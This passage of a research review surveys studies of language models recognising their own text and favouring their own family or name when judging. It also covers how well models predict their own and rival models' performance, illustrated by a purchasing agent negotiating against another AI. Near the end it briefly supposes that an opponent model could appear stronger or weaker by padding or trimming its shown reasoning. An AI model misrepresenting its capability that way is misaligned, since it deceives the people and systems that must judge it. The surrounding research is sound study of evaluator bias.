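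Results on code are more negative. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found little sign of self-recognition when it asked models which of two programs they had written and compared their answers with simple rules, such as choosing the longer program. Models may still contain some of the information needed to recognize their own work. According to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), their internal activations clearly separate model-written news summaries from human-written ones, though telling two models apart is a different task.

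### Newer models know the lab but not the version

The models in *Know Thyself?* are more than a year old, and the best current models are far better at naming the company behind a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and op-eds. Five recent models then had to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. This does not directly repeat the earlier experiment, because the models were asked who wrote a text rather than whether it was their own.

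| Model guessing | Correct lab, texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Correct lab, texts by the other eight labs | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Some models still tend to choose famous names. Sol and DeepSeek mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, even though Sol was about as good as Fable 5.2 at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text.

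Even the best guessers rarely identified the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three best guessers usually named an older model from the same lab, as one would expect if their training text was written before the newer models came out.

An agent could make the same error about its opponent. Suppose the purchasing agent ran on Fable 5.2 and received an unsigned bid written by Gemini 4 Carbon. It might well recognize Google's style but decide that the author was an earlier Gemini model, and then underrate its opponent by relying on that model's record. Desai and colleagues did not test contract bids, though, and style may be harder to recognize in them.

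### What an identity error does to the rating gap

If a model misjudges its own rating, its estimate of the rating gap is off by the same amount. In the Arena scores that St. Amand and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 1453 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 is rated 1386, so if Sonnet 4.5 mistakes itself for Sonnet 3.7, it underrates itself by 67 points. Against an opponent it correctly rates at 1453, it would estimate its chance of winning at 40% instead of 50%. It would then accept a settlement worth 45% of the prize, even though competing has a higher expected payoff.

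A model that mistakes itself for a stronger rival overestimates its own ability. Qwen 2.5 72B had 1302 points on the same list. If it mistook itself for Sonnet 3.7, it would rate itself 84 points too high and predict that it would win 62% of its contests against models of equal strength.

A model that mistakes itself for a more famous one may underrate itself, because the famous model may be older. Kimi K2 had an Arena score of 1419 and GPT-4o had 1345, so if Kimi K2 took itself for GPT-4o, it would underrate itself by 74 points. Whether a model overrates or underrates itself depends on which version it mistakes itself for, but most studies of identity confusion record only the company. Arena scores also reflect how much people like a model's answers, so the same mistake could matter more or less in a negotiation than the score gap suggests.

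An identity error can also distort the model's view of the frontier. A model that mistakes itself for its predecessor may assume the predecessor's earlier knowledge cutoff, extrapolate too much progress since then, and overrate the strongest current systems. It would also underrate itself, and both errors would make it more likely to settle. An outdated view of its particular opponent could partly offset this effect.

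All of this assumes that a model bases its self-estimate on the name it gives, but it could instead judge its chances from the task or from a general confidence learned in post-training. The overconfident debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment bet on themselves even when the prompt said that their opponent was equally capable, which suggests that such confidence doesn't depend much on knowing which model is which. Researchers could test this by giving the same model different names and comparing its bets. *Extreme Self-Preference* manipulated identity in this way, but it tested whether a model's preferences follow the name, not whether its estimate of its own strength does.

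## Bias toward the model's own family

Own-family bias is a model's tendency to rate models from its own developer or model line higher than their measured quality warrants. It can make even a model that correctly identifies itself misjudge a rival. Most research on this bias concerns "self-preference", a term researchers use for several tendencies. A model may prefer text in its own style, even when it can't identify the author. It may favor anything labeled with a name it takes to be its own. It may also judge its family to be more capable than others.

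The purchasing agent from the earlier example could favor its own family in three ways. If Sonnet 4.5 reads two unsigned bids and prefers the one by another Claude model, it is responding to style. If it prefers whichever bid has "Claude" written at the top, it is responding to the name. It might also predict, before seeing any bid, that a Claude model will write a better one than Gemini 4 Carbon. Only this prediction is a capability estimate, and most experiments on self-preference don't measure it, because they only have a model grade finished text.

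### Separating bias from quality

A model that gives its own answers high marks may simply have written good answers. To tell bias from quality, researchers need an independent measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. They had nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts. Trained raters scored the answers on six dimensions, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the nine models scored them too. The researchers then fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. Apart from a term for the dimension, it is

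judge's score = a + b × human score + s × own + f × family

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. Otherwise each is 0. The number a reflects how lenient the judge is in general, and b reflects how closely it follows the human raters. For work that people rate equally good, s is the extra credit the judge gives its own answers, and f is the extra credit it gives answers from other models in its family.

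Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated judge with a = 0, b = 0.8 and s = 0.25. If people score an answer at 0.5, this judge gives it 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it. A rival's answer would need a human score of about 0.81 to get 0.65.

The effects in the real data were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The self-bias was around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of judge could decide which of them scored higher.

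Because the method depends on the human scores, if a judge's score reflects a real strength that the raters missed, the regression counts the difference as bias. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was only modest after correcting for chance. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the judge's family and got similar results. This makes careless human rating an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show why the judges favored models from their own family.

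### Judges from the same family

A judge that scores its own answers may favor them for reasons that don't extend to the rest of its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which judges never scored their own outputs. They used four model families whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared pairs of answers from different families and saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 if the judge preferred it both times, 0 if it lost both times, and 0.5 if the judge's choice changed with the order. The table shows average scores.

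| Family | Its answers' score from its own family's judge | Its answers' score from the other three judges | Score its judge gave the other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

Awuni and colleagues measured bias by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. All four families scored higher with a judge from their own family than with the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. The gain was 7.6 points for both Yi and Qwen. The effect remained when the verdicts of human readers who did not know which model wrote each answer were added. Comparing the scores a judge gave its own family with those it gave the others mixes bias with quality. That comparison makes the Qwen judge appear strongly biased (0.620 against 0.460) and the Yi judge unbiased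 (0.497 against 0.501), but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four overall and Yi's were the weakest.

The average gain equals about 47 points on the Elo scale. A bias of this size could affect the purchasing agent's chances regardless of what the agent believes about its rival. If a judge from the agent's own family awards the contract and has this bias, the agent would win about 57% of otherwise even contests. An agent that put its chances at 57% for this reason would be right, and its confidence should not count as underrating the opponent.

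Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per word fragment to text from their own family as to text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes the bias, since a shared feature could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. But the result fits a preference for a style better than a belief about capability, because a Qwen judge can favor Qwen's style without having any view on how strong Qwen models are. All four families date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

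Researchers often try to limit this bias by drawing judges from several families. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to decide whether a model responds acceptably to prompts that involve risks to children, and calibrates the panel against the judgments of parents and clinicians. A mixed panel keeps one family from dominating, but its members can still grade models from their own families, and this panel graded responses from GPT-5.4 itself. Any leniency there would make a family look safer rather than more capable. The makeup of a panel can matter a good deal, since in Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

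### Blinded judging

In blinded judging, the judge is not told which model produced each output, so any remaining favoritism must come from the text or from the judge's guess about which model produced it.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran a blinded test on much newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The main measure was

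rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Every judge ranks the same answer, so writing a better answer does not in itself raise a model's number.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, 2.94 positions. The other judges ranked its answers about 4.7 on average, while Sol ranked them about 1.7. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one position. It nearly always ranked them first, for a difference of 0.97. This smaller difference therefore doesn't show that Opus is a fairer judge than Sol.

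Ansari and colleagues tested for family bias by comparing the two judges from each family with the six from outside it. The family's own judges ranked its answers 1.27 positions higher. They point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it can't cleanly separate bias toward a model's own answers from bias toward its sibling's. But if models had no bias toward their siblings, including the sibling's rankings would have cut the figure roughly in half. It stayed as high as the figure for the models' own answers, so if the average counts both judges equally, each model must have raised its sibling's answers by about a full position too.

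Rank bias measures disagreement with other models, which isn't necessarily error. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so Sol may have been right to rank some of its own answers higher than the other seven judges did. But all eight models are unlikely to have been right to favor themselves, because they were ranking the same lists.

Other blinded results point in both directions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model picked its own answer regardless of which answer came first. From this they subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked an arbitrarily designated answer in pairs by other models. Eight models favored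 their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favored its own answers most strongly, picking them 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the purchasing agent, was at the opposite extreme, picking its own answer in both orders only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Sonnet 4.5 may judge its own answers unusually harshly. Or the two scoring models may have overrated Claude's answers, in which case the pairs weren't equal and Sonnet 4.5 was correct to prefer the others. Human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the scoring models about which pairs were equal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, so such an error is possible. In either case, the result is a reason not to assume that every model prefers its own answers.

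If style drives favoritism in blind judging, the favoritism should disappear when there is no prose to judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each model picked 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores, but after the researchers adjusted for how good each model's choices were and how strict each judge was, the advantage was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

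That figure leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With them included, the advantage was 0.18 points, though it was no longer significant once the analysis let the effect differ from judge to judge. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so there were differences for the judges to recognize, and they still did not favor their own family's selections. This supports the view that wording and style account for most of the blinded effect, although choosing story ingredients is very different from answering medical questions.

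Hiding the names may also be less effective than it used to be. The best current models can usually tell which of the major labs a text comes from, so a judge may still favor a text because of who it guesses wrote it. Those guesses can be systematically wrong, as with the older models that attributed almost every text to GPT or Claude.

### What a name adds

A reputation effect is a change in judgment caused only by the model name attached to a text. Researchers can measure it by putting different names on the same text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged the posts without names, with the correct names, and with two sets of false names. The table shows how often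 each judge chose its own post as the best of the three.

| Judge | No names | Correct names | Own post carries the name Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 11% |

When the posts were unlabeled, each judge chose its own more often than the one in three expected by chance. Labeling a judge's own posts "Gemini" cut that share sharply for all three judges, including Gemini, which chose its correctly labeled posts 11% of the time. When the same posts were labeled "Claude", Gemini chose them 51% of the time. The text and the judge stayed the same, so the names caused both the fall and the rise.

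This is closer to a capability estimate than the blinded results, because a judge that marks a post down for the name Gemini is treating the name as evidence of poor work. But the judges assessed only short blog posts, and all the votes concerned the same ten titles. The votes were also relative. When one post gained the name Claude, another lost it, so the votes alone can't show whether Claude's name helped or Gemini's hurt. The judges' separate quality ratings suggest that both happened. Posts with Claude's name got the highest ratings for coherence and posts with Gemini's name got the lowest, but these ratings moved by at most 12 percentage points, while the votes moved by up to 50.

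Chae and colleagues object that tests with real names mix self-preference with reputation. When Claude raises its score for a post with Claude's name on it, it may be favoring itself or sharing a general high opinion of Claude. The posts also show each model's style. To remove both problems, the researchers returned to the sets of story ingredients and left out model names. A prompt described a set as "your own selection" or as the choice of "another language model", and each description was true half the time. They paired sets that the judge had scored almost equally when it did not know who had chosen them.

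Judges scored sets 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when the sets were described as "your own" than when they were attributed to "another language model". Which model had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges favored sets labeled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for these sets and barely changed its scores for the others. GPT-5.5 kept its scores the same for sets labeled as its own and lowered its scores for the others by 0.34 points. Six judges both raised scores for sets labeled as their own and lowered scores for the others.

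For an agent that faces a rival, GPT-5.5's pattern is the more worrying one, because it directly lowers the rating of the other side. It could reflect a belief that other models generally do worse work, but it can't be a judgment of any particular rival, because the label named no opponent. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and overall quality but lowered them for feasibility. A simple belief in one's own superiority wouldn't explain the lower feasibility scores.

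Ansari and colleagues tested the models' real names on 200 of their medical questions, and the names made little difference. Average rank bias fell from 1.24 without names to 1.15 with them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 2.98 to 2.90. The average decrease was statistically significant, but after the researchers corrected for testing eight judges, Claude Opus 5 was the only individual judge with a significant decrease. Most of the favoritism in that study therefore doesn't depend on visible names.

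Differences in labeling may explain why this seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' result. A judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to recognize the name as its own, which isn't necessary when the label is "your own selection". Models often don't know their exact version, so some judges in the medical study may have taken their own label for that of an unrelated model, or at most another model in their family.

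Rank bias also compares a model's ranking of itself with the other judges' rankings of it, so it falls when the model ranks itself lower or the others rank it higher. If the other judges moved Opus up after seeing its name, Opus would appear less biased even if it ranked itself the same. A small change in rank bias therefore doesn't rule out a reputation effect.

### Assigning a false identity

If favoritism depends on a name, it should shift to a different name when a model is led to take that name as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* first tests this with word associations. A prompt gives a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and the model writes one of the names after each word. A score of 1 means the model wrote its own name after every pleasant word and the rival's name after every unpleasant one, and 0.5 means no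 preference.

With no information about its identity, GPT-4o scored 0.53 for GPT over Gemini. The score rose to 0.94 when one added line identified the model as ChatGPT, and fell to 0.002 when the line identified it as Gemini. Its preference between companies also shifted, from 0.98 for OpenAI over Google when identified as ChatGPT to 0.10 when identified as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted in the same direction but by less, from 0.85 to 0.44 for Google over OpenAI.

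The same thing happened with Kingo, a model the researchers invented. Models that identified as Kingo associated it with pleasant words and favored Ramp AI, its fictitious developer. There was nothing to know about Kingo, so a belief that it was strong can't explain these associations. They show a preference for a name, so they aren't evidence of what a model believes about a rival's capability.

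A later experiment in the paper comes closer to that. The researchers posed as an executive considering security software and as a hospital considering a medical chatbot, and asked models to rate the products on a seven-point scale. The descriptions of a product differed only in which company's model it ran on. The table shows how much higher or lower each model rated the product that ran on its own family.

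| Model, and the comparison | Software, true identity | Software, rival's identity | Chatbot safety, true identity | Chatbot safety, rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT over Gemini | +0.12 | −0.28 | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4o, GPT over Claude | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.25 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over GPT | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over Claude | −0.01 | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.38 |

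Rating a product that runs on Gemini at least partly means judging how well Gemini would do the job, so these ratings are the closest that any of these experiments comes to a capability estimate. No one measured how good the imaginary products were, but the ratings can't all be right, because GPT-4o rated the GPT-based software above the Gemini-based software when it identified as ChatGPT and below it when it identified as Gemini. A sentence about the rater's identity is no evidence about the software. So for GPT-4o, at least, a mistake about its own identity changed how capable the rival appeared, as well as how capable its own family appeared.

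Gemini rated the Claude-based chatbot as safer than the Gemini-based one even when the identity line was true, so the line did not fully determine the ratings. Claude's good reputation could explain this result, but reputation can't explain the whole table. Averaged across the two identity conditions, GPT-4o rated the Gemini-based chatbot above the GPT-based one, while Gemini did the reverse. A false identity may have a stronger effect than a true one. Both models are old, and current ones might discount the identity line more.

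### Which way the errors push

Own-family bias and reputation can be added into one expression for the rating gap:

estimated gap = true gap + F + R(own) − R(rival)

F is the number of rating points by which a model overrates a system for belonging to its own family. R(own) and R(rival) are the points that each system's name adds beyond what its measured strength justifies, and either can be negative. Because F raises the estimated gap, own-family bias by itself makes a model underrate its rivals, but a large enough R(rival) makes it overrate them instead. Suppose two systems are equally strong, F is 30 points, R(own) is zero, and the rival's famous name adds 80 points. The estimated gap is then −50, and the model puts its chance of winning at 43% instead of 50%.

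No experiment described here measured these quantities in rating points for a contest, but the blog-post experiment suggests whether each might be positive or negative. When a Claude model faces a Gemini model, Claude's good reputation and Gemini's poor one would both add to the Claude model's own-family bias, and it would underrate its opponent. For the Gemini model, the same reputations would work against its own-family bias. They outweighed that bias in the blog-post experiment, where Gemini chose its own posts far less often once it could see who wrote them. If the same pattern held in the contract example, the purchasing agent would compete too readily and a supplier's agent running on Gemini would settle too readily.

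Reputations also go out of date along with the rest of a model's knowledge. Sonnet 4.5's training data covers only older Gemini systems, and a model trained in 2026, after Gemini's later successes, may have quite different associations with the name. A name can keep its prestige after the systems that carry it have fallen behind, and models then overestimate those systems.

The direction of the bias may depend on whether the purchasing agent sees the bidder's name. If Carbon's bid were unsigned, Sonnet 4.5 would have mainly the text to judge, and in Yang and colleagues' test it tended to prefer other models' answers to its own. The agent could therefore overrate Carbon's unsigned bid and still underrate Carbon when given its name.

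## Predicting another model's performance from records and transcripts

A name or a writing style gives the purchasing agent little evidence of how well Gemini 4 Carbon will do its job. A firm that has dealt with the supplier before may have better evidence, such as a record of which of Carbon's past answers were right, or transcripts of its work. The agent also has to judge its own chances, so it matters whether a model can predict its own performance better than another model's.

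### Does a model know itself best?

A model might have privileged self-knowledge, meaning some internal sign of doubt that no outsider can see, much as people can often tell when they are guessing. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Generalized Correctness Models* using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They had Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B answer the questions, then fine-tuned each model on graded answers to predict its own correctness and, separately, the other model's.

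When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. It scored 83.5% on MMLU, while Llama scored 78.3%. To remove this advantage, the researchers hid the answers and had the models predict from the question alone. Llama then predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

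That tie is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well as either model. If neither predictor learned much beyond this base rate, they would tie whether or not Llama had privileged self-knowledge. But Xiao and colleagues also found little sign of an advantage without training and in other model families.

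In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models that take images and text to predict their scores on 11 kinds of task, such as counting objects and reading charts, rather than on single questions. Before answering any test questions, each model estimated what percentage of 100 new questions of each kind it would get right. On average, 26 open-weight models predicted 84% and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest commercial models underestimated their scores, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12.

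The models were also poor at predicting which tasks were hard for them. Given two kinds of task, they picked the one they were worse at in 52% of cases, weighted by the size of the difference. The average accuracy of the other open models predicted it correctly in 94%. When prompted to predict the performance of "a typical vision-language model" instead of their own, the models picked the task that was harder for them in 59% of cases.

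To see whether such predictions would help with a decision, Kim and Moon simulated a model that can pass questions to a stronger system. There were 550 questions, 50 of each kind, and the model handed them over kind by kind, starting with the kind it expected to do worst on. Every question it passed on counted as correct. Let A be the accuracy over all 550 questions, averaged over every possible number of questions handed over. Then

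hand-off score = (A − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

A_random is the result of handing over the kinds in random order, and A_best is the result of handing them over in order of the model's actual accuracy. A score of 0 is no better than chance, 1 is ideal, and −1 means the order was exactly backwards. Ordering the kinds by the models' stated predictions scored 0.02 on average, while ordering them by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

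Some private information does appear once a model starts to answer. Kim and Moon had each model answer questions without telling it whether it was right, and recorded the probability it assigned to its own replies. After removing what the other models' accuracy could explain, they checked whether the remainder matched the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. With five questions of each kind, the correlation was 0.26 for the model's own answer probabilities and −0.01 for other models' probabilities on the same questions. The correlation for stated predictions was 0.12, not clearly different from zero.

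These models have a weak form of privileged self-knowledge, but it isn't very useful. Ordering the tasks by answer probability gave a hand-off score of 0.11 with five questions of each kind and 0.22 with all of them. This is probably because most of what determines a model's accuracy is not private. Task difficulty accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, the models' overall levels for 36%, and each model's particular strengths and weaknesses for only 20%.

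An average over other models shows which tasks are hard, but despite the 0.84, it can't show which of two competitors is stronger, because it is nearly the same for both. The main experiments also used little or no reasoning before the answer. When Kim and Moon turned reasoning on for two models, the other models' average lost its advantage for Qwen3.8-27B (51%, against 56% for the model's own predictions) but kept it for Gemma 4 31B (89% against 78%).

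### What a record of past answers adds

If a model has little advantage in predicting itself, other models' records might be as useful to it as its own. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the graded answers of eight models, including itself. It then predicted its own correctness with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for a copy trained only on its own record. The combined model received the same total amount of training as eight separate models, one per target, and was more accurate for every target, by 2.2 points on average.

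It also worked for Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight models it had seen. Its predictions were accurate 80.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. It did less well on new questions. After training on MMLU, its stated probabilities on a trivia dataset were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a predictor trained on trivia. Recalibrating with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 3.1 points. For the purchasing agent, this suggests that a record of how other models handle contracts could be more useful than a record of how Carbon answers exam questions.

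A model's name can help predict its performance when the predictor has seen that model's record. In a version where the predictor saw the target model's chosen answer but not its explanation, removing the target's name during training lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The predictor had learned from thousands of graded answers how reliable each named model was, unlike a judge that marks down a blog post because the label says Gemini.

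The purchasing agent can't retrain itself mid-negotiation, but someone can put a record in its context. Xiao and colleagues tried this by showing the predictor the five most similar past questions, with the target's answers and grades. Qwen3 32B's accuracy in predicting Gemma 3 27B rose from 80.7% to 83.3%. Qwen3 8B did not improve on the same target, and its accuracy in predicting Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.4% to 74.3%. Using such a record seems to require a fairly capable model, though all of these models are old and small by current standards.

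Kim and Moon gave models a record of their own earlier answers. With 15 graded questions per task, the average error in predicted accuracy fell from 22 points to 12. With the same answers but no grades, it fell only to 19. An agent in a negotiation can read everything its opponent has written, but it usually has no grades showing which moves were good.

Even with the grades, the models predicted less accurately than if they had simply repeated the percentage of correct answers in the record, which gave an error of about 9 points. When the prompt stated only the number of correct answers, they still tended to predict something higher. When the prompt presented another model's record as their own, their predictions moved 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records. This makes it plausible that they could use an opponent's record too, although the experiment never asked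 them to rate an opponent.

### Estimating strength from transcripts

Benchmark scores can't distinguish between models that solve every task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the way a model solves an easy task reveals how well it will do on harder ones. The researchers took science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity tasks that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. They then collected transcripts of correct solutions from models released in the following half-year. One of the three older models compared pairs of transcripts for the same task, in both orders, and chose which came from the more capable model.

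Turning these verdicts into an estimate requires some reference models of known strength. If the judge prefers the new model in w of n comparisons with one reference model, the smoothed log odds are

ℓ = ln[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]

Comparisons between pairs of reference models show how sensitive the judge is, meaning how much ℓ rises for each unit of real difference in capability. If that sensitivity is k, then

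estimated capability = reference model's capability + ℓ/k

Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 60 of 80 comparisons. Then ℓ is ln(61/21), or about 1.07. If k is 1, the new model is 1.07 units stronger than the reference model. A judge half as sensitive would have produced the same verdicts for a difference twice as large. The full method combines such estimates across many reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to more reliable ones.

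The researchers compared the estimates with capabilities measured separately on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. The estimates were typically off by about half a unit. By comparison, the average coding model in the study improved by about one unit between those two half-years.

However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress, giving every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. In coding, that average rose from −0.91 in early 2025 to 0.31 in late 2025. Adding the same rise again predicts 1.52 for early 2026. Using that value for all eight new models gives a mean squared error of 0.14, compared with 1.15 for assuming no progress. The judge's error for that period was 0.11, against a baseline of 1.64, on a somewhat different set of questions.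 A simple trend would therefore have captured most of the improvement over the baseline in coding. In mathematics, the trend would have predicted about 2.1, which is too high, since most of the new models were between 1.0 and 1.7. The trend also gives every new model the same value, whereas transcripts can be used to tell strong new models from weak ones.

Comparing two transcripts worked much better than grading them one at a time. When the judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10, the error was 1.01. In an example from the paper, two models solved the same physics problem, and both received a 6. In the direct comparison, the judge chose the stronger model both times because its solution contained a full derivation. The judge missed a mistake in that derivation, so it reached the right verdict partly because the work looked thorough.

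Transcripts from some fields also helped predict capability in others. The table shows the error in predicting coding and cybersecurity capability from each kind of transcript.

| Transcripts judged | Error for coding | Error for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Baseline, no transcripts | 2.14 | 1.39 |

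Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted capability in mathematics and science about as well as those fields' own transcripts did. But mathematics transcripts did not predict capability in coding or cybersecurity significantly better than the baseline.

The researchers could not tell whether the type of task or its subject matter was responsible. The coding and cybersecurity tasks were agentic, meaning that the model worked through many steps with tools. Their transcripts show how a model plans, reads the results of its actions and recovers from mistakes, and those habits may matter in any field. A solved mathematics problem shows little besides the model's reasoning. It also gave the judges a weaker signal to begin with, since even their predictions of mathematical ability weren't significantly better than the baseline.

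### Watching an opponent work

Suppose the purchasing agent has transcripts of Carbon handling earlier orders. These are closer to agentic work than to exam answers, which is encouraging. The agent should probably compare them with transcripts of other models handling the same orders instead of judging Carbon in isolation. It would also need the measured strength of those other models, because comparisons alone would rank the models without showing how far apart they are. The strongest reference models matter most. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, removing them hurt the estimates more than removing the weakest did.

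An opponent normally hides its private reasoning, and an agent that sees only the opponent's finished emails can't see its tool use either. Removing the reasoning from coding transcripts raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, and removing tool use from cybersecurity transcripts raised it from 0.20 to 0.79. Still, when the researchers hid every model's reasoning, the judge did better than the baseline for each of six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

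The most relevant result for a model facing a newer rival concerns the study's first five reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, a judge from late 2024 placed all five between 2.1 and 3.0 units below their measured capability. Each of these errors was larger than the gap between the strongest and weakest reference models, which was about 1.8 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three other new models. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the error for the reasoning models, but with so few models this could be chance.

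This is underrating in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that older models always underrate newer ones. In late 2025 and early 2026, the judges' error did not grow with the distance between a new model and the strongest reference model. The underrating seems to come from a new way of working rather than from greater strength alone. Those judges were at most six months older than the models they judged, while Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year older than Carbon, so there was more time for a change that Sonnet 4.5 would miss.

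Unlike the models in the study, a negotiating opponent also has reasons to seem stronger or weaker than it is. If a judge gives credit for a long derivation without checking it, an opponent could probably seem stronger by showing more steps, or weaker by leaving them out.

### Predicting work that doesn't exist yet

The purchasing agent has to predict the result of work that nobody has done before the first bid arrives. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) measured a related skill in current models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs for eight past competitions and then carried them out. Half of the prompts asked for a change that would improve the score, and half for one that would worsen it. The same three models, along with Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then predicted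 the new score from the current code and the proposed change. The analysis kept 269 of the proposed changes and measured each one's effect on the score in standard deviations of the effects on the same task.

| Model | R² | Slope of predictions against results | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
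| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² is the share of variation that predictions and results have in common, so random guessing would get an R² of about 0. All five models did better than that, but so would a model that only recognized whether an idea was meant to help or to harm, even though many ideas moved the score the wrong way.

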